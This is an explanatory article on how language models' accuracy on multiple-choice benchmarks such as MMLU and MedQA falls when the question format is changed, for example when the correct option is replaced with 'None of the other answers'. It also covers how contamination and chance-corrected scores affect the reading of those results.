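# How language models' accuracy falls when the format of a test question is changed

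## Multiple-choice tests and what changing their format means

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and computing again. Much of the evidence about what these models can do comes from exams, especially multiple-choice ones. Hanna and Feng (2026) explain in *A, B, C, or Stable?* that these tests are popular because they cost little to run and a computer can mark them. Developers use the scores to compare models. People also cite scores on professional exams, such as those for doctors and lawyers, to argue that a model is fit for use in those fields.

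Treating a high exam score as evidence that a model is fit for use assumes that a model which picks the right option can still apply that knowledge when the format changes. Researchers test this assumption by keeping the question and changing the format. They remove the correct option, replace its text with "None of the other answers", or have the model indicate its answer by the language it replies in. Others change one condition in a famous puzzle. Accuracy often falls, sometimes sharply, and researchers disagree about why.

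### The parts of an item and its altered forms

Test writers call a question together with its possible answers an item. The question itself is the stem, and the options are listed below it, each usually labeled with a letter. The answer key is the option that the test writers marked as correct, sometimes mistakenly. The other options are distractors, wrong answers written to look plausible.

Here is a simple item in its original form and three altered forms. The stem, "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?", is the same in the first three rows.

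| Form | What follows the stem | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Oxygen; B. Nitrogen; C. Carbon dioxide; D. Argon | B |
| None-of-the-others replacement | A. Oxygen; B. None of the other answers; C. Carbon dioxide; D. Argon | B |
| Answer deletion | A. Oxygen; B. Carbon dioxide; C. Argon | No listed option |
| True/false statements | No stem. Four separate statements: "Oxygen makes up most of Earth's atmosphere", and the same for nitrogen, carbon dioxide and argon | False, true, false, false |

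The replacement form removes the word "nitrogen", so a model can no longer succeed by linking the stem to a familiar word. It can rule out the three gases one by one, or recall nitrogen and check that it isn't listed. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) reports a large experiment based on this change.

Answer deletion removes the correct option from a question, leaving only wrong ones. A model that declines to choose any of them is abstaining, while one that chooses anyway is making an invalid forced choice. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) counted a reply as good if the model pointed out that no option was right or gave the unlisted right answer. In one of their sample prompts, the question is 0 + 0 and the only options are 1 and 4.

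The true/false form splits one multiple-choice item into four questions. A model given the statements separately must judge each one without comparing it to the others.

A conditional language rule works differently, since the prompt lists no options at all. The model gives its answer by replying in one language or another:

> If Earth's atmosphere contains more nitrogen than oxygen, respond to the task in Italian. If it contains more oxygen than nitrogen, respond to the task in English. Task: name an animal that lives in the sea.

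Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, wrote 4,000 items in which a condition determines the language a model should answer in. The correct answer to one item is any sea animal, as long as its name is in Italian. In one of the arithmetic examples, the condition is whether 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5. They told the models to add no commentary and cut replies off after ten tokens, so a model had no room to work out the condition in writing before choosing a language.

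### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

Many format experiments take their questions from MMLU, a test introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Random guessing earns 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9%. People without special training, recruited on an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%.

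Within a few years, the test no longer distinguished the best models from one another. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) reported in *MMLU-Pro* that GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023 and that most leading models of early to mid 2024 scored between 86% and 87%. They suspected that having only three wrong options per question made shortcuts too easy, and that too many questions tested knowledge without requiring much reasoning. Some questions were also unanswerable or had a wrong answer key, which limited how high a model could score.

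MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, with 12,032 items in 14 fields and up to ten options per item (9.47 on average). Its developers ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 items that more than four of them answered correctly. They then added harder problems from other collections, had GPT-4-Turbo write more wrong options, and had experts check the result. GPT-4o scored 87.4% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro.

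These scores are now out of date, but a test on which models score near the top is still useful for a format experiment. If a model answers almost every original question correctly, its accuracy can fall a long way when the format changes.

### How testers read a model's choice

Researchers have more than one way to determine which option a model has chosen. Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with "Answer:" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens A, B, C and D. They counted the most probable letter as the prediction, without having the model write anything. Another method compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. In *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare questions, an option's score is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, an average that keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long.

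The third method is to let the model write a reply and then find the answer in it. Wang and colleagues had a program search each reply for "answer is" followed by a letter, and then for a second pattern if the first was missing. If both searches failed, the program picked an option at random.

Scoring a model by its letter probabilities always produces an answer, even when the model was about to reply with something else, which is a serious weakness for altered items. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Each prompt quoted a multiple-choice item and asked for a forecast of how many readers out of 100 would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. On 118 of 120 prompts, the most probable first token from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was an answer letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted item. The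 five permitted numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but the scoring method still returned a forecast because it rescales the probabilities of the permitted replies to sum to one.

The same thing would happen to the nitrogen item after answer deletion. A tester who compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B and C will always find a most probable letter, and so can never observe an abstention. Such an experiment needs written replies, which are often the only option anyway. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark built on fables, letter probabilities were available for open models run locally and in part for GPT-4o, but not for Claude 3.5 or Gemini Flash 2.0.

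A model can write out its reasoning before giving the letter of its answer. This reasoning is called a chain of thought, and each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. A reasoning model is trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering, typically through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are examples from early 2025.

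Letting a model reason before it answers can change its score as much as changing the question's format does. Hanna and Feng gave GPT-4.1 mini the same 1,140 MMLU questions with and without an instruction to reason first, and its accuracy was 89.1% with the instruction and 81.8% without it. An experiment that asks for only the letter is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would do if it could reason first. However, *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025), a critique of multiple-choice testing, cites evidence that models can justify correct choices with written reasons that do not reflect how they made them.

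### Contamination and the paired design

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. MMLU is an obvious candidate for contamination because its items came from public web pages, the collection itself is public, and developers train models on huge amounts of web text. A model trained on an item and its answer may be able to repeat the answer without working it out.

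*BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reports that ten models were more accurate on contaminated items than on clean ones. The models may have recalled the answers, but this result alone is weak evidence of that, because questions that appear widely on the web may also concern better-known facts. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data. Sánchez Salido and colleagues list indirect checks, such as comparing release dates, searching the web for the items and prompting a model to reveal whether it has memorised them, but they consider all of these limited.

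Changing the format offers another indirect check. It uses a paired design, in which the tester asks the same model for the same knowledge in the original format and in an altered one, then measures the difference in accuracy. Both versions of the nitrogen item depend on the same fact about the atmosphere. If a model gets the original right and the altered version wrong, the error probably isn't due to not knowing that fact, though the model may have guessed correctly on the original. Comparing two unrelated tests would not allow this inference, because one might cover harder material.

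Each pair has four possible outcomes: right both times, wrong both times, right only in the original format, or right only in the altered one. Suppose that when the format of 100 items changes, a model goes from right to wrong on 25 and from wrong to right on 5. Its accuracy falls by 20 points, and all the information about the effect comes from the 30 items that switched. McNemar's test, which Hanna and Feng used to compare ways of putting the same questions to a model, uses only the counts of 25 and 5 to check whether they differ by more than chance would produce.

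Góral and colleagues used a similar control. Besides the version with two wrong options, they gave each model the same question with one right and one wrong option. GPT-4o answered 100% of the control questions in simple addition correctly, so if it picks one of two wrong sums, weak arithmetic is not the reason. They also ran each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, in case a model favored the first or second position.

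The paired design keeps the required fact constant, but whichever items are chosen, the altered version may take more work to answer. For people as well as models, recognising "nitrogen" in a list is easier than ruling out all the other gases. A fall in accuracy may therefore come from failure to recall the fact, from the extra step, or from a tendency to avoid "None of the other answers". Separating these causes requires further controls.

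### Measuring the fall

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% is a drop of 20 percentage points and a relative drop of 25%, because 20 points is a quarter of the original 80%. Papers often use the same "%" sign for both, and the choice of measure can make a result look larger or smaller. For example, the average loss of 57% on MMLU in *None of the Others* is a relative drop.

Neither figure takes guessing into account. A score of 30% is poor on a four-option test and far above chance on a ten-option one. Sánchez Salido and colleagues therefore also report a chance-corrected score, Cohen's kappa. For items with *M* options it is

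kappa = (accuracy − 1/*M*) / (1 − 1/*M*)

With four options, an accuracy of 70% gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. With ten options, the same accuracy gives about 0.67. A kappa of 1 means the model answered every question correctly, 0 means it matched random guessing, and a negative value means it did worse than guessing. For example, a model that never picks "None of the other answers" scores 0% on the items where that option replaces the correct answer, which with four options is a kappa of −0.33.

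The correction matters most for weak models. Two models from the same English MMLU experiment had almost the same relative drop under none-of-the-others replacement (the kappa values here follow from the accuracies by the formula):

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, replacement | Percentage-point drop | Relative drop | Kappa, original | Kappa, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 24 | 27.0% | 0.85 | 0.53 |
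| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 29% | 11 | 27.5% | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, began only 15 points above chance and ended 4 points above it, so it lost most of its advantage over random guessing. After the change, o3-mini was still 40 points above chance. The relative drop makes the two models look equally robust, and the percentage-point drop is even more misleading here because it makes the weaker model look more robust. A model that starts near 25% has little room to fall, so for such models the scores before and after the change are more informative than any single measure of the drop.

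Sánchez Salido and colleagues advise against correcting this by taking a relative drop in kappa, because a model with a kappa of zero is performing at chance and still gets some answers right. They therefore calculated their percentages on plain accuracy.

The formula needs more care with the other two altered forms. A model that always answers "false" gets three of the four true/false statements about the atmosphere right without knowing anything. One remedy is to give credit only when all four judgements are correct, which random guessing achieves one time in 16. After answer deletion, no listed option is correct, so testers can't measure accuracy in the usual sense. Instead, they count how often the model abstains, gives the correct answer even though it isn't listed, or picks one of the wrong options.

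## Replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers"

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, of the Spanish university UNED, replace the correct answer with "None of the other answers" to find out how much a model's exam score depends on recall. They released a first version of their study in February 2025 and a journal version in January 2026. Accuracy falls sharply in both, but in the journal version they attribute less of the drop to contamination.

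### How the test works

The researchers used MMLU in English and in a manual Spanish translation. A script removed every question whose options already included "None of the above", "All of the above" or something similar, because such an option would clash with the new one. This left 13,346 questions usable in both languages. They added UNED-Access 2024, a set of 1,003 unpublished questions from the university's entrance exams, written in Spanish and translated into English by hand. Models are much less likely to have trained on these questions. The researchers could replace the correct answer in 950 of them.

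Each model answered both the original and the altered questions. The prompt gave no worked examples (a "zero-shot" test), asked for only the letter of the answer and ended with "Letter of the correct answer:". Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero. The results cover 16 models. One passage in the first version says 15, but the journal version, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026), also says 16.

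The researchers argue that a model can't answer the altered question by recall alone. In the nitrogen question, "None of the other answers" has no particular connection to the atmosphere, so the option that best fits the question is now a wrong one, such as oxygen. They argue that a model has to examine and reject each of the other options to answer correctly.

That is a little too strong, since a model can also recall "nitrogen" and notice that it isn't listed, without considering the distractors. A model that has memorised only the letter of the answer doesn't even need to recall "nitrogen", because B is correct in both versions. The replacement therefore defeats the particular habit of choosing the option whose wording best fits the stem.

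### Results on MMLU

Accuracy fell for all 16 models, by very different amounts. These are five of the results on the English questions:

| Model | Original | Replacement | Percentage-point drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 24 | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 46 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 26 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 12 | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 57 | 86% |

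Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o score two points apart on the original questions. On the altered questions, their ranking reverses and the gap grows to 18 points. No one could have predicted this from their MMLU scores. Across both exams and both languages, accuracy fell by between 10% and 92.5% in relative terms.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 9% is the strangest result, because random guessing would have earned 25%. If the change had only made the model's knowledge useless, its score should have fallen to about the level of guessing. The lower score means that something steered the model away from the right choice.

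"None of the other answers" is correct on every altered item, so a model's accuracy is the share of items on which it picks that option. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked it about one time in eleven. The score alone doesn't show whether the model chose distractors because they fit the question so well, avoided an option with that wording, or did both.

A high score also doesn't show that a model checked anything. A model that always picked "None of the other answers" would score 100% without reading the questions. *RealFin* (2026), a test built on finance questions that lack necessary information, replaced the correct option with "none of the above" and graded both the choice and the explanation. On the English questions, several models, including OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, chose the right option more than 85% of the time but gave a valid reason only 8% to 30% of the time.

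### What happens when the new option is wrong

Researchers can look for a preference by including questions where "None of the above" is a wrong option. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 28 models of 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It used three versions of MMLU questions: the standard one, one with "None of the above" in place of the correct option, and one with it in place of a randomly chosen wrong option. The models were also made to write out their reasoning before answering.

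Accuracy fell even when the models had room to reason. When "None of the above" was correct, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by a similar amount in the UNED study, where the prompt asked for only the letter, so the letter-only prompt is unlikely to be the main reason for that drop.

When "None of the above" replaced a wrong answer instead, scores stayed close to the standard ones and the models kept nearly the same ranking (a correlation of 0.98). The mere presence of the phrase therefore does not confuse them. But they may still be reluctant to choose it, since that reluctance would not lower their scores when the phrase is a wrong answer.

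Two other experiments by Tam and colleagues suggest that models are reluctant to choose the new option. In one, they reworded the option without changing its meaning. GPT-4o-mini scored 47.6% with "None of the above" and 37.6% with "Answer not found". The same change lowered the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 32.3% to 13.4%. If a model had worked out that every other option was wrong, the wording of the last one should hardly matter.

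In the other experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B on questions with the option as either the answer or a distractor. They tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to favor the correct one. The comparison model had the same kind of training on questions without the option.

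| MMLU questions | Comparison model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard format | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| "None of the above" is correct | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| "None of the above" is a distractor | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |

DPO doubled the model's accuracy on the altered items and brought it within six points of the standard score, which barely changed. The model can't have learned much new law or biology from this training. It probably already knew enough to reject many of the distractors but chose them anyway. The trained model also picks "None of the above" more readily, including when that answer is wrong (last row).

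Vision models also tend to avoid this option. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) measures the probability that models answering questions about videos give to each option after the correct one is removed. The models give "None of the above" a probability close to zero, and they are about as confident in the distractor they pick as in their ordinary answers. The researchers tested one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with "None of the above" in each of the four positions, and found that position did not explain the failure.

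People also do worse on such questions. Tam and colleagues cite an earlier study by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "None of the above" was the correct answer. The students and the models took different tests, so these results don't show which group copes better. But because students who had studied for an exam lost about 20 points, it is hard to treat a model's 24-point drop as proof that it only memorises.

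### Questions that do not suit the replacement

Some of the fall in accuracy comes from the questions themselves. One MMLU item asks what an unborn vertebrate is called once it has developed the basic structure of its kind, and offers "a zygote", "a blastocyst", "an embryo" and "a fetus". If "None of the above" replaces the correct answer, "a fetus", then "an embryo" becomes tempting because it is the stage just before. Tam and colleagues left out questions like this one, whose options form a progression, and kept only those with a single exact answer. They also left out MMLU's moral scenarios, which ask whether a short story describes something clearly wrong.

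By these criteria, 73% of questions in science, technology and mathematics suit the replacement, but only about 50% in the social sciences. GPT-4o sorted the questions, and people checked a sample of 200. The researchers report that the checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 72.4% of the sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. These figures can't both be right, because kappa is never higher than the raw agreement, so it is unclear how reliable the sorting is.

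Sánchez Salido and colleagues filtered far less. Their script looked only for options that would clash with the new one, and kept about 95% of MMLU. It could not detect questions that ask for the best of several defensible options. When the best option in such a question is replaced, the second-best remains, and a model that picks it is marked wrong for a fairly reasonable mistake. Some of the drop in the UNED results must come from these questions, but probably not most of it, since DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro still lost 25 to 30 points on the more heavily filtered questions.

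The same pattern appears across subjects. Tam and colleagues found a much smaller drop in mathematics than in business ethics, but their figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics, while the main text gives 18% for college mathematics and 66.3% for business ethics. They suggest that a model solves a mathematics problem first and then looks for its result among the options. If the result isn't there, "None of the above" is the obvious choice. In business ethics, a model has to compare the options with each other, and one will always seem better than the rest.

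o3-mini's scores on the UNED entrance exam fit this explanation well. In mathematics, its kappa on the English questions was 0.98 both before and after the replacement. In psychology it fell from 0.85 to 0.26, and in literature from 0.65 to 0.05, which is hardly better than guessing. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, fell much less in psychology, from 0.86 to 0.68.

### Is the fall a sign of contamination?

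The first version of the UNED study treats the fall in accuracy as evidence that the models had been trained on the test questions. If so, accuracy should fall more on MMLU, which is public, than on UNED-Access, a private entrance exam. As expected, the average relative drop in English was larger on MMLU (57%) than on UNED-Access (50%).

The difference is only seven points, though. Models lost half their accuracy even on unpublished questions, so exposure to the test questions can't be the main cause of the drop. The models may still have relied on associations learned from other text, such as the many web pages that mention nitrogen and the atmosphere together.

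Even the seven points may have another source. MMLU questions have four options, but many of the entrance exam's questions must have three. Kappa scores on the exam fall below −0.33, the lowest value possible with four options, in several subjects, and one reaches −0.50, the score for answering every three-option question wrong. With three options, guessing is right a third of the time instead of a quarter, and a model has two distractors to reject instead of three.

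Kappa, which corrects for guessing, still fell more on MMLU than on the private exam. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.79 to 0.44 on MMLU and from 0.78 to 0.56 on the private exam. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 0.81 to 0.20 on MMLU and from 0.82 to 0.33 on the private exam. Contamination may account for some of the difference, but how much is unclear from this comparison, because kappa does not correct for the extra distractor or for the different subjects on the two exams.

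A separate estimate also suggests that contamination plays a modest role. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a text-matching scan of 513 MMLU questions, which found 13.8% of them contaminated. The paper estimates that this raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category, which is much less than the 24 points that o3-mini lost. Another test, which checked whether six models could reconstruct parts of the questions, flagged 72.5% on average, so the measured amount of contamination depends heavily on the detection method.

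The second argument in the first version concerns language. A model is more likely to have seen a question in its original language than in a translation, so contamination should make the drop larger in the original. The abstract claims that it did. The averages point the other way on both exams:

| Exam | Average relative drop, original language | Average relative drop, translation |
|---|---|---|
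| MMLU | 56.85% (English) | 58.43% (Spanish) |
| UNED-Access 2024 | 49.78% (Spanish) | 50.16% (English) |

The drop was larger in the translation by about 1.5 points on MMLU and by less than half a point on the entrance exam. Both differences are small and in the opposite direction from the prediction.

Drops this similar do not rule out contamination, though. According to *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), a model trained on test questions in one language can gain an advantage on the same questions in another. If so, translating an exam does not remove the contamination, and comparing the drops would miss it.

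In the journal version, Sánchez Salido and colleagues instead describe the differences between languages as minimal and read them as a sign that models generalise well from one language to the other. They also note that models did slightly better on the private exam than on MMLU, and conclude that the difficulty of the questions matters more than exposure to them. They still treat the larger drops on MMLU as evidence of contamination, but describe only "partial contamination effects". This is closer to what the results support, but the better scores on the private exam are also weak evidence, because three-option questions are easier to guess. Measured by kappa, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well on the two exams before the replacement.

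### Which models held up best

Large models could also lose a lot of accuracy, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mixtral-8x22B did. Newer models tended to lose less than older ones, and the researchers single out the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, as the most robust. In the journal version, they conclude that how developers train a model matters more than its size.

DeepSeek's relative drop of 10% on the English version of the entrance exam is the smallest in the study, but this result is less reliable than it looks. On the original English questions, the model ranked below Mistral-7B, a 2023 model with a tenth as many parameters, yet it came fifth out of 16 on the Spanish version. In elementary mathematics on MMLU, its kappa was 0.21 on the original English questions and 0.64 after the replacement. Since removing the right answer can't make arithmetic easier, the original run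 probably underestimated the model, perhaps because a prompt that asks only for a letter led it to skip its reasoning. A low starting score makes any later drop look small.

That leaves o3-mini as the main evidence that training for reasoning helps. It had the highest accuracy on the altered MMLU questions, and its accuracy in mathematics barely fell. But o3-mini could reason before answering, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to answer at once, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the training from the effect of that reasoning.

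A high score on the original questions is only a rough guide to robustness. On English MMLU, models with higher original accuracy tended to have smaller relative drops (correlation −0.47), but with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.067). The correlation was −0.78 on the Spanish version of the private entrance exam. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a reliable sign of reasoning only where contamination is low. The other two correlations, −0.59 on Spanish MMLU and −0.60 on the English version of the entrance exam, give little support to this conclusion.

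### Newer models

All the models in the UNED study are well over a year old, and several generations have followed them. The evidence on these newer models comes from tests that are similar but not identical to the replacement. In *RealFin*, GPT-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V3 had large drops in accuracy when "none of the above" was correct, especially on questions in Chinese. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) covers GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 models, but it measures whether they abstain when no option is valid.

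*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, June 2026) covers the widest selection of recent models. It tests whether a model that writes something can later judge it by the same standard. This matters for automated systems in which a model reviews its own work, such as a coding program that writes a change and then checks it. Mancoridis and Hitzig devised 12 tests of this kind and gave them to ten models, using questions from MMLU and four other collections.

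In one of the tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that all the original options are wrong, and adds "None of the above" as the correct option. For example, it changes "What is 3 + 5?" to "What is 3 + 15?" but keeps the other options close to 8. The same model then answers the new question in a separate prompt, and passes if it picks "None of the above".

A second test also involves rewriting, but without the new option. The model changes the question so that the option just before the original answer becomes correct. For instance, a question about the capital of France, with London listed before Paris, turns into one about the capital of England. Here are the scores of four models on both tests, corrected for chance in the same way as kappa, with standard errors in brackets:

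| Model | "None of the above" becomes correct | Previous option becomes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 (0.15) | 0.26 (0.16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.31 (0.21) | 0.47 (0.21) |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.42 (0.17) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.13 (0.16) | 0.47 (0.17) |

GPT-5.2 scored barely better than chance here, while o3-mini answered most of the altered MMLU questions correctly, but the two tests differ in who changed the questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues changed the questions themselves and knew that the new option was correct. In Mancoridis and Hitzig's study, the model rewrites the question and may accidentally leave one of the old options correct. Picking that option is then the right answer but still counts as a failure. Mancoridis and Hitzig checked the format of the models' replies and found that few were malformed, but this check would not catch a well-formed question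 with the wrong answer key.

The second column suggests that this happens a lot. Three of the four models scored below 0.5 on the "None of the above" test, and all four did so on the test that doesn't involve the phrase. Rewriting a question to make a chosen option correct seems to be difficult in itself. The standard errors are very large, probably because each model had only a dozen or so questions that counted, and chance could explain the gap between the two tests for GPT-5.2. These scores are too uncertain to show whether the weakness of 2024 persists in the models of late 2025.

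Mancoridis and Hitzig combined all 12 tests into one consistency score and compared it with how often each model repeated clinical errors that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these errors, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions. This finding rests on a comparison of ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict how often the model went wrong on that concept.

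## Medical exam questions under several changes

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) applied the none-of-the-others replacement to a medical licensing exam. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) gave models each medical question in seven forms and counted how often the models got all seven right.

### Six models and 68 checked questions

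The JAMA Network Open study uses MedQA, a collection of questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The researchers sampled 100 questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then reviewed the changed questions and confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them.

One MedQA question describes a newborn whose left forefoot turns inward but straightens when someone tickles the edge of the foot. The correct option is "Reassurance", because the condition usually goes away without treatment. The other options are a brace and two operations, so if "Reassurance" is missing, a test-taker should reject all three.

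The clinician's check deals with a weakness of the UNED study, whose script could not detect questions where the second-best option becomes defensible. The problem may be common in medical exams, where many questions ask for the most appropriate next step. But only one clinician did the check, so it is unclear how much a second would have agreed.

All six models answered without worked examples and wrote out their reasoning first. The relative drops here follow from the counts in the paper:

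| Model | Original | Replacement | Percentage-point drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (92.6%) | 57 of 68 (83.8%) | 8.8 | 9.5% |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 (95.6%) | 54 of 68 (79.4%) | 16.2 | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60 of 68 (88.2%) | 42 of 68 (61.8%) | 26.5 | 30.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 of 68 (92.6%) | 40 of 68 (58.8%) | 33.8 | 36.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 of 68 (85.3%) | 33 of 68 (48.5%) | 36.8 | 43.1% |
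| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 (80.9%) | 29 of 68 (42.6%) | 38.2 | 47.3% |

The figures are drops in percentage points, although the paper calls them "relative accuracy drops". DeepSeek-R1's drop of 8.8 points, for example, is six questions out of 68. The paper numbers its models differently in the text and in the table, so the rows above match models to scores by the size of the drop.

Press accounts added further errors. Dolan (2025) claims in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* that performance sometimes fell by more than half, but the largest relative drop was 47%. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* gives DeepSeek's total errors as six, but the model got 11 of the altered questions wrong. Six is the drop in its number of correct answers.

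The 95% confidence intervals are wide because the test has only 68 questions. They run from 2.7 to 18.9 points for DeepSeek-R1's drop and from 27.0 to 51.4 for Llama's. The intervals are also doubtful, because every bound is a multiple of 1/74, whereas resampling 68 questions should give multiples of 1/68. They may come from an earlier version of the test with 74 questions.

Bedi and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1's decline as statistically significant, but they report only the net change of six questions. By an exact McNemar test, a net loss of six is significant at the 5% level only if no question went from wrong to right (p = 0.03). If seven answers went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, p would be 0.07. The four non-reasoning models' scores fell too far for this to matter.

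The researchers argue that a model should do equally well on both versions if it reasons, because the medicine hasn't changed. This is a demanding standard, since students also do worse on such questions, and a model may know the medicine but avoid the new option.

These results are more informative about reasoning models than those of the UNED study because all the models here reasoned before answering. The two reasoning models still lost much less accuracy than the other four. Training for reasoning therefore seems to help beyond asking a model to think step by step, although two models and 68 questions are limited evidence.

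The paper lists the small sample as a limitation, along with the lack of worked examples, document retrieval and further training. Bedi also told Dolan that other ways of testing reasoning might reveal different strengths and weaknesses.

### Seven forms of each question

Cocchieri and colleagues, at the University of Bologna, used 1,259 questions from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA (a collection from Indian medical entrance exams) and 895 from six medical subjects in MMLU. Each model answered every question in these forms:

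| Form | What changes |
|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing |
| Fixed position | The correct option is always D |
| No labels | The options have no letters, and the model writes out its choice |
| Roman numerals | I, II, III and IV replace A, B, C and D |
| Select incorrect | The model names the three wrong options |
| None provided | "None of the provided options" replaces the correct option |
| Open | The model sees no options and writes its own answer |

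To compare the forms, the researchers matched each reply to one of the original options. For example, they counted "None of the provided options" as the option it replaced. For the open form, one language model matched the answer to an option. If none matched, a second model judged whether the answer was still medically valid.

They then calculated two measures. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven forms. ReCon is the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven forms, whether right or wrong.

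Suppose two models each answer ten questions in seven forms, and each gets 63 of the 70 answers right. Model A makes one mistake on each of seven questions. Model B makes all seven of its mistakes on one question, always choosing the same wrong option.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| ReAcc | 30% | 90% |
| ReCon | 30% | 100% |

Model A has high accuracy but a low ReAcc because a single mistake on a question keeps that question from counting toward ReAcc. Model B's perfect ReCon includes the question it always gets wrong, so a high ReCon alone doesn't make a model trustworthy.

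### Larger models and medical models

Here are the results for five of the 11 models, averaged over the three question collections:

| Model | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, none provided | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 64.1% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.1% | 63.5% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3% | 54.4% | 43.4% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.4% | 42.0% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
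| Llama-3-8B | 65.6% | 30.1% | 8.9% | 17.3% |

A model's ReAcc can't be higher than its accuracy on its hardest form, which for all five models was the one with "None of the provided options". GPT-5-mini's ReAcc is only six points below its accuracy on that form, so its low score mostly reflects this one change. Without that form, its ReAcc rises from 58.0% to 72.4%.

Within the Llama and GPT-OSS families, the larger model is more reliable. But GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, has a higher ReAcc than Llama-3.3-70B, which has more than three times as many parameters. Without the "none" form, Llama is slightly ahead (60.6% to 59.2%), so the reasoning model's advantage comes mainly from recognising that the right answer is missing. This fits the JAMA Network Open results.

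Both studies tested Llama-3.3-70B. In the Bologna study, its accuracy on MedQA fell from 83.1% to 41.7%, a drop similar to that on the 68 clinician-checked questions in the other study. The Bologna paper reports no such check of its "none" questions, so some may have a defensible second-best option. The similar drops suggest that such questions explain little of this model's lost accuracy, though a sample of 68 allows only a rough comparison.

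Cocchieri and colleagues also compared three small medical models with the general models from which their developers had made them. In each cell, the general model comes first:

| General and medical model | Accuracy, none provided | ReAcc, all forms | ReAcc without the "none" form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and Llama3-Med42-8B | 30.1%, 29.4% | 8.9%, 12.9% | 19.3%, 29.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini and MediPhi-3.8B | 36.0%, 25.1% | 14.8%, 11.6% | 25.8%, 27.7% |
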